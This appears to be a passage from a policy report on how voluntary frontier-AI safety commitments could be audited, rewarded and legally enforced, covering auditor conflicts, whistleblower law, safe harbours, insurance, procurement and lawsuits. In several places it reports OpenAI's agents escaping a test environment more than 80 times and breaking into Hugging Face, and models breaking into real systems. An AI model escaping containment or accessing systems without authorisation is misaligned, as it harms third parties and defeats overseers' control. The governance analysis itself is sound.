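| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | The institute, within the access a company grants | The institute holds back commercial and security secrets | The institute, selectively |

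Public funding removes one conflict of interest but can create others. A government that wants its national companies to beat foreign rivals may not want to publish bad news about them. It may also cite security to hide its own failures. METR can publish more freely, but it has no legal power to demand documents.

### Conflicts of interest

The more an auditor depends on a client's fees, the stronger its reason to keep that client happy. If one client provides 40% of a small firm's revenue, a harsh report could lead to several layoffs. An auditor that also sells the developer advice or model tests has more revenue to lose and may end up judging its own work. But an auditor also has a reputation to protect, because its approval will eventually be worth little to honest clients if it approves everyone.

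Refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small to check it, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. These facts don't show that METR has softened a finding. Its discovery of the monitoring flaw suggests it looks hard for problems, but its access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

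Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

Several remedies would help:

- Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.
- Developers can choose a reviewer that sells them no other services.
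- Cooling-off periods can stop an evaluator from moving straight to a developer. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.
- Evaluators can publish the terms they worked under. Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. The same standard requires evaluators to have a policy on reporting the vulnerabilities they find, as Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* notes.

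A stronger remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to pay auditors and assign them to companies. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a failure. This would be harder to arrange voluntarily, since a company that expected a bad report could refuse to pay.

Charnock and colleagues would still let developers choose their evaluators, but under stricter terms. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company still failed to act.

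### Too few qualified auditors

Few organisations can do this work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* rates the Big Four accounting firms highly on compliance reviews and on handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo know frontier models very well but, as of 2025, had no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviews and internal investigations but probably don't know enough about frontier AI.

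Pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm would cover most of the gaps, though it could leave staff unsure who is responsible for what. It also wouldn't increase the number of AI experts. METR already has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each of the accord's six signatories needs an auditor by the end of the year. If all six want the same few experts, reviews will be short or late, and evaluators may have to neglect their research and tests of new models.

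Standard contracts and shared methods would make each assessment quicker to set up, and steady demand should encourage new firms to enter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let a second team check the first team's work.

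### Reports to government

Developers can also report on themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for telling governments about dangers before they cause harm. Existing databases recorded harms from AI products already in use, but not near misses or weaknesses that nobody had exploited.

Under the proposal, governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about a developer's dangerous abilities, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would learn about its training runs, methods and planned uses. A developer would get its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, so that it couldn't benefit from their openness while keeping its own failures secret. A leading developer might still prefer to stay out, because it would learn less from its rivals than they would learn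 from it.

A report is useful only if someone can act on it. Kolt and colleagues want the agency that receives reports to have good security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. How a company delivers a report also matters. OpenAI, for example, emailed its notice of the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs.

Governments and developers have put parts of this idea into practice. When the paper appeared, an order from President Biden already required developers to report on the training and testing of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another,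 which is similar to the exchange between developers that the paper proposes.

Outside evaluators can check a developer's report against internal records, and employees can say what it left out.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees have strong reasons to stay quiet. They may fear dismissal, believe nothing will change, or own shares that would lose value if a release were late. Confidentiality agreements can also leave them unsure what they may tell a reviewer. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

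Developers can reduce these fears by offering anonymous reporting, letting reviewers hold private interviews, and explaining exactly what confidentiality agreements cover. But a voluntary promise not to retaliate is weak protection, because the company itself decides whether it has broken the promise.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report concerns. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, employees who report a breach of a framework can be protected.

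Protected employees can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection doesn't cover many of the people who might notice a problem, such as a contractor or an engineer with no safety duties who discovers that colleagues skipped a test. General California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but breaking a voluntary commitment may be legal. SB 53 also omits journalists and private evaluators such as METR from its list of those who can receive protected reports.

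### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the case concerned confidential material allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

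The fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter on 8 October denying the allegation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed it to the company's safety and oversight groups and warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had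 fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what the policies said. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, even when the recipient is a safety organisation, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI was also the subject of METR's investigation, so a dismissal over contact with METR would worry other employees even if it was justified.

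SB 53 may not have helped the researchers. Their work probably made them covered employees, but the law would not protect a disclosure made only to METR.

OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessors include rules on discussions with employees. For these rules to work, staff need to know in advance what they may tell an assessor and who can approve an exception. Otherwise, their safest response to a difficult question is to say nothing, and an embedded assessor may learn little more than one working off-site.

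## Which rewards could make voluntary compliance pay?

Governments can offer companies that follow a voluntary rule protection from lawsuits, public contracts or faster permits for data centres, and insurers can charge them lower premiums. Protection from lawsuits has the most detailed proposal, but California dropped it from its bill before passing the bill in 2026. Faster permits would probably tempt the largest developers more than public money would, because these companies can raise money easily but still need sites and electricity.

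A company can sign up to get a reward and still not comply. Suppose following a rule costs a developer $80 million a year, and signing brings benefits worth $100 million. The developer would sign, but it could then skip the work and save the $80 million. If inspectors had a 20% chance of catching it and cancelling the benefits, it would expect to lose only $20 million. Unless getting caught harmed it in other ways, complying would pay only if the chance of detection were above 80%.

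### Safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability in return for meeting a standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one for frontier developers. It would protect them from tort claims, in which people seek damages for a wrongful act that injured them or cost them property. The scheme would work as follows:

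1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security, and developers can choose to apply for its certificate.
3. The body audits each certified developer once a year.
4. A certified developer owes no tort damages for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
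5. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The body can withdraw the protection from a developer that doesn't comply.
7. The commission audits the bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores its clients' breaches.

The protection covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a company's own test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Ball would also leave civil rights and consumer protection law untouched.

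Ball argues that tort law is a poor way to deal with misuse of a technology that people use for almost everything. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. Lawyers also tend to pursue the richest defendant, who may not be the most to blame. His example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business harmed someone while using Manus, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Tort law is also expensive to run. Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

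The comparison with phone companies is imperfect because a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball accepts that developers should do these things and wants certification to require both.

The offer would appeal most to a large developer with many American users and substantial assets. If it expected misuse claims to cost $200 million a year and certification to cost $50 million, it would join. A start-up with few assets, or a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts, would have much less reason to join. Developers that publish their model weights might be especially keen to join, because Ball expects courts to hold them liable however careful they were. A victim could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

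### Lenient certifiers, weaker government and unpaid victims

Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost and methods. But they might also compete to be lenient. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, compares them to credit rating agencies in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these private firms gave good ratings to very risky loans, and close scrutiny came only after the damage.

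Ball's main safeguard is that when the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer certified by that body loses its protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient certifier, and B's model causes a major disaster. If the commission revokes the certifier's licence, A can be sued too, which gives A a good reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt for frontier AI, which has so few developers that one certifier could easily cover most of them. A commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

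He also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. These measures would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

Leicht's deeper worry is that private certification would weaken the government. The scheme attracts developers only while they fear unpredictable lawsuits, so legislators who want it to succeed have a reason not to fix liability law. Officials who rely on private bodies may also lose their understanding of the technology, and those bodies have no power to stop a dangerous release. Leicht still sees merit in private governance if the government builds its own expertise at the same time.

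Ball replies, in effect, that the government is unlikely to build enough. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The bureau lacked money and modern computer systems despite support from both parties. This is a fair warning about a new AI regulator, but it also applies to Ball's commission. An underfunded commission would struggle to notice that a private certifier had become lax.

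Victims could also go uncompensated. If a certified developer is careless but not grossly negligent, someone harmed by a user's misuse can recover damages only from the user, who may be a criminal with no money. Ball offers two weaker versions of the protection. One covers only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. The other is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He acknowledges that weaker protection would attract fewer developers. For catastrophic risk, the threshold seems better because it keeps developers liable for the worst outcomes.

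### What happened to the idea in California

California's SB 813 began as a more generous version of this proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have chosen the private certifiers. A certificate would have protected both the developer and any business using the product from claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

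The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars despite noticing serious faults. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Ball's own scheme avoids this case because it excludes self-driving cars and denies protection to reckless developers.

The bill's safeguards were also weaker than Ball's. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, argued that courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. If so, immunity would make the most difference where a certifier's standards were bad.

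Legislators weakened the reward in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does for a company facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| September 2026, as enacted | Counts as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

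The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These verifiers may charge the companies they assess a normal market fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the reward for doing so is small because a court might have considered the audit anyway. The law will probably increase the supply of credible auditors more than the demand for them. CIO Dive describes a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state register of AI auditors.

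That could still be useful. Industry groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". The committee thought the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard.

Ohio's House Bill 628, which had committee hearings in March 2026, stays closer to the original idea. It would have the attorney general license verifiers. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, a developer whose system caused injury or property damage would get a rebuttable presumption against liability if a verifier had approved the system. In its fiscal note, the commission says it expects this to affect very few civil cases in the near term.

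Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of verification bodies in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Fathom later reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act would also use licensed verifiers, but it would require large developers to hire them rather than reward those that do.

Safe harbours can also protect researchers who test AI models. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest this legal protection as a near-term improvement. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards could then report it with less fear of a lawsuit. This wouldn't reward a developer for complying, but it would make some breaches easier to find.

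### Why liability stops deterring at the edge of bankruptcy

A safe harbour is only as attractive as the liability it removes, and liability works poorly when the possible harm is enormous, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster this year. A $400 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.6%, saving society $1.2 billion on average (0.4% of $300 billion). But the developer can lose only its $30 billion, so the precaution is worth $120 million to it (0.4% of $30 billion). It would decline to pay even if every victim were certain to sue and win. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $100 billion to lose.

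The richest developers are worth more than that on the stock market, but a company can't pay victims with its market value, which could collapse after a disaster. The damages from some disasters would also exceed even Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation. If a pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion.

LawAI, a legal research institute, gives two further reasons why ordinary liability leaves frontier developers with too little incentive to be careful. The developers are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, and when one of them pays for safety research, its rivals get much of the benefit.

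Leicht also doubts that liability would deter developers who believe that one sufficiently powerful model will transform the world and make them immensely rich. If he is right, a safe harbour wouldn't attract those developers either, because they wouldn't value protection from liability.

### Insurance

Insurers can encourage precautions by charging less to companies that take them and refusing to cover those that don't. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how this worked for fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Most governments do, partly because insurers grade how well each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly.

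But insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem of limited assets. In the example above, full cover for a 1% chance of a $300 billion loss would cost at least $3 billion a year. The developer's own expected loss is only $300 million (1% of $30 billion), so it wouldn't choose to buy full cover. It might buy $30 billion of cover for a little over $300 million. The precaution would then reduce its premium by about $120 million, much less than the $400 million the precaution costs.

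If the law required developers to insure against the full loss, the precaution would cut the premium by $1.2 billion, and the developer would gain by taking it. But an insurer would have to be able to pay $300 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 0.5% of the loss in the example.

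Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases where insurers reduced harm overall and cases where they did not. He examines how market features affect the outcome, including whether companies are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). Insurers are more likely to help when they can measure a danger and inspect their clients, but both are difficult in frontier AI.

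So far, many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to do so in August. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through two common kinds of business policy, general liability (which covers injuries and property damage to other people) and professional liability (which covers mistakes in a company's work).

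Other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. A company might believe its cyber policy covers an AI agent that deletes a customer's records, then discover after the accident that its insurer disagrees.

Companies can buy policies written specifically for AI, but most haven't. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but other reports also describe insurers pulling back from covering AI. Hinton adds that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is right, insurers can't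 just reuse the checklists they developed for hacking.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. This combination of supervision and insurance is close to what the theory recommends. But Harbor's intended customers are businesses that use agents, and $10 million is far too little to insure a frontier developer against catastrophe.

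Frontier developers could insure one another, as American nuclear operators do, so that each would lose money if another were careless. But each would have to let its rivals, or a trusted inspector, see how it works.

Safe harbours and insurance can also conflict. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable, and suggest that insurers could then charge verified developers less. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the success of verification. But if verification frees a developer from all liability for misuse, the developer no longer needs insurance against those claims and would lose the extra scrutiny of insurers with their own money at stake.

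### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy AI from companies that don't follow a voluntary rule. The rule remains voluntary because a developer can sell to other customers, but a company that accepts a government contract takes on a legal duty to comply. The contract can also be much more precise than a public pledge. For example, it could require the developer to report serious incidents within 72 hours, admit an approved auditor, and give 30 days' notice before weakening its safety framework.

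If a supplier breaks such a contract, the government can withhold payment or cancel it. A supplier that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can also face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, with damages of three times the government's loss. Officials still have to check compliance, as the Defense Department learned when it let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity.

California tried to set conditions for buying a wider class of AI in 2024. SB 892 would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a procurement standard. A government that refuses to buy a product also has to go without it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because parts of it would delay existing technology projects and make them more expensive, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

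Government purchasing would most affect developers that rely on public contracts. A contract worth $300 million a year would add only about 1% to Anthropic's revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. Anthropic might still want the contract, because banks and hospitals may trust a company that has passed a government's checks. Ball thinks that for developers selling to large businesses, this kind of reputation could be worth far more than avoiding a fine.

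Private customers can set their own conditions too. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a RAND report (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), recommends that major purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups consider safety when deciding whom to buy from, fund or cover. The recommendation is based on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a possible crisis. These methods can show that the idea is feasible, but not how much it would change a developer's behaviour. Private buyers also care mainly about their own losses. A bank, for example, has more reason to ask whether a model will leak its customers' data than whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon.

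The threat to stop buying is weakest when the government has few alternatives. Few American companies have frontier models, and perhaps one or two will have the best model for a particular job, such as finding flaws in military software. Once an agency has built its systems around a model, switching also becomes slow and costly. A developer in this position can miss a safety deadline and expect to keep the contract.

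Agencies can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier and by using smaller penalties. A threat to withhold 10% of a payment is more believable than a threat to shut down a system that thousands of officials use. An agency that doesn't want the safeguards is a harder problem. An intelligence service, for instance, may prefer a model that helps with hacking, and could use its contract to ask for fewer restrictions.

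### Permits, computing power and secrets

Some rewards are valuable because companies can't easily get them elsewhere. Ball discusses a proposal to relax federal permitting for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and calls it "eminently achievable". It would address the protection of model weights, one of the worst parts of companies' record on voluntary compliance.

A faster permit can be worth a great deal to a developer. Suppose a new data centre would earn $4 billion a year. A permit that let it open six months earlier would be worth about $2 billion, so the developer would gladly spend $500 million on better security to get it. Demand for electricity makes such permits more valuable. E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* reports plans for nearly 680 American data centres and cites an estimate that data centres could use 9–17% of the country's electricity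 by 2030, up from 4–5%.

The Trump administration has already combined promises from AI companies with help on energy, though not for safety. In March 2026, companies including Amazon signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) links the pledge to Trump's idea of letting AI companies produce their own power. The companies promised to pay for all the power delivery upgrades their data centres require, but E&E News notes that the White House didn't say how much of the grid this covers. A safety agreement could easily leave the scope of its promises unclear in the same way.

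Permits have two other weaknesses. The government loses most of its influence once the data centre is running, unless the permit allows officials to suspend operations after a breach. Permits also help companies build computing capacity faster. If the main danger comes from a race to train more powerful models, offering them could improve security but speed up the race.

Public computing power would appeal to a different group, smaller developers. OpenAI already uses far more than the EU's planned gigafactories would offer, so it would have little reason to accept conditions for a share of them. A smaller European company such as Mistral might accept them. For example, the EU could ask Mistral to publish the full safety framework it promised in Seoul before giving it access.

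Research grants have the same limitation. They would work better for universities and non-profit laboratories, which rarely train frontier models.

Classified information is valuable even to the richest companies, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier showed. But withholding it from a developer that refuses an audit is a poor punishment, because if the developer doesn't know which questions suggest a weapons project, its model becomes more dangerous to everyone. Governments should probably share urgent warnings with every developer that can keep them secret, and reserve closer cooperation for those that comply.

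Companies may also want a legal way to learn from one another. Ball notes that rivals risk breaking competition law if they exchange information directly, and that a government or private body could act as a go-between. Membership in this exchange could depend on following the rules, although excluding a careless developer would again deny it information that might make it safer.

*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) combines several of these rewards, drawing on 49 interviews with technology executives and policymakers and an analysis of 150 AI bills in Congress. The government would first choose a goal. Officials, companies and civil society would then write standards for evaluating AI systems, and independent auditors would certify the systems in tiers. Legislators and courts would decide who pays for harm. Lessons from audits and accidents would improve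 the standards.

Certified systems could get faster treatment from regulators or enter a "sandbox", a trial period with temporary protection from liability. Faster treatment helps only where a company needs permission. It could help the maker of an AI medical device, but would offer little to a frontier developer in the United States, which generally doesn't need approval to release a model. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the audit market they propose didn't yet exist, and warn that it could produce "audit and process theater".

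### Matching the reward to the gap

The tools differ in which form of the compliance gap they could close:

| Tool | Not signing | Signing a vague text | Breaking a commitment | Withdrawing later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Attracts developers that fear lawsuits | Helps if certifiers set precise standards | Annual audits may reveal it | The developer loses its protection |
| Liability | Can apply without a signature | A court decides what care was reasonable | A lawsuit may reveal it after harm occurs | Liability remains |
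| Insurance | Little effect unless someone requires cover | A policy can set precise conditions | The insurer may refuse to pay | The premium may rise |
| Purchasing | Attracts developers that want the contract | A contract can set precise duties | The government can withhold payment | The duties last until the contract ends |
| Access | Attracts developers that need sites, power or information | A permit can set precise conditions | Officials can suspend access if they find out | Little effect once a data centre is running |

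None of these tools would easily reach a developer such as DeepSeek, which has signed none of the main commitments. It doesn't need an American permit to build in China, and American victims would struggle to collect damages from it. Companies that use its models in the United States are easier to reach, because an insurer could refuse to cover them or a government could refuse to buy their products.

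When breaches are secret, spending more on inspection may achieve more than offering a larger reward. In the example at the start of this section, the same $100 million reward would be enough to make the developer comply if the chance of detection rose from 20% to 85%. If the chance stayed at 20%, the reward would have to exceed $400 million.

Of the five rewards, government purchasing is the most promising for preventing withdrawal, because a contract can fix a company's duties for several years. Anthropic and OpenAI were free to weaken their safety frameworks when competition increased. If either had signed a three-year contract to follow its original framework, it would have had to get the government's consent to weaken it or accept the penalty for breaking the contract. The contract would need to cover how the company develops and releases all its models, since a promise about only the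 version sold to the government would leave the rest of its business unchanged.

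## When should voluntary rules be backed by law?

A voluntary rule most needs legal backing when a company can gain by breaking it without the people it endangers knowing. Some legal backing already exists. American consumer law punishes companies that deceive the public, California makes the largest developers follow their own safety frameworks, and the EU has binding duties that companies can meet by following an optional code. These laws differ widely in what they require and in the consequences for companies that ignore them.

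### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

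Suppose a developer's website says "we test every model for dangerous abilities before release", but the company skipped the tests for its last two models. This is a false factual claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims like it are material, so the agency would have good grounds to charge the company with deception. If the website said only "we care deeply about responsible testing", the FTC would struggle to show what a reasonable reader took that to mean.

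Promises about the future are harder to treat as deception. A company that sincerely promises to test its models and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. But it may be deceiving people if it stops testing and leaves the promise on its website.

Deception law covers only part of the compliance gap. A company can be liable for breaking a clear promise, but not for never making one, and usually not for openly withdrawing one. The law also protects consumers specifically, and the 2023 White House commitments were made to a government, so the FTC would probably need to show that a company had repeated them to its customers in a way that could influence them.

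The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even if the company made no promise about it. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. This power may suit AI accidents better, because when an AI agent steals someone's data, that person has usually never read the developer's safety framework.

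For a first deceptive claim, the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it. A company that breaks the order can be fined. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed an investigation of the two companies and others on 30 September. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) points out that executives had signed the 2026 accord the day before, although the investigation had begun months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises CBS and ABC reports, says officials are examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and plan to request information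 from METR as well as from the developers. METR's records could be useful because they may show what a company knew while it was reassuring the public. But the FTC hasn't said which statements or conduct it is examining.

### When a broken promise misleads investors

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, over a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They must show that the company made the statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that it caused their loss. The rule also covers shares in private companies.

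A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter test for claims in its registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. Buyers can sue over an important false statement there without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic has been in this position since its share offering in November 2026. Suppose its registration statement had falsely said that an outside team reviewed every model. If the news cut the share price from $83 to $63, buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or at most $19.6 billion across the 980 million shares in the offering, which is far more than almost any consumer-protection penalty.

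But a company can avoid this liability by disclosing its weaknesses. Anthropic's prospectus said that its models had broken into real systems and warned that safety measures might fall behind. An investor who buys shares after reading that warning would struggle to claim that the company hid the danger. Securities law gives a developer a reason to describe its precautions accurately, which helps outsiders, but it doesn't require the developer to take any. Damages also go to people who lost money on their shares, not to anyone the model harmed.

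### California's suit against OpenAI

Most states have their own consumer laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. California used its law on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on two statutes.

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while its agents were escaping from the test environment and OpenAI missed or ignored the signs. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state proves this, the case will show that a voluntary safety promise can have legal consequences even if no safety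 law required it.

The other statute lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a large number of people. California counties and cities used nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for homes despite knowing its dangers, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Applying nuisance law to AI is more ambitious because the paint was already on people's walls, while much of the danger in the OpenAI case lies in what the company's next experiment might do.

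*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to repay people who lost money and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

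The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, 80 incidents would cost only $200,000 at the full rate of $2,500 per violation. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted a million misleading communications by OpenAI, the total at the full rate would be $2.5 billion.

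OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cites the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in, and its stronger safeguards. These may persuade a judge that OpenAI has improved, but they don't address the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

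### A non-profit's suit over the same break-in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, had sued OpenAI seven weeks earlier, on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST is suing in its own name and wants court orders instead of damages, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The suit is not a class action on behalf of people harmed by the break-in.

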